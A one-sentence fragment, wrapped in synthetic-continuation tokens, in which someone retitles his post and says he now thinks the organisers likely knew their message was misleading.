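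He eventually changed the title of his post and wrote that he now thought it more likely that the organisers knew their message was misleading.
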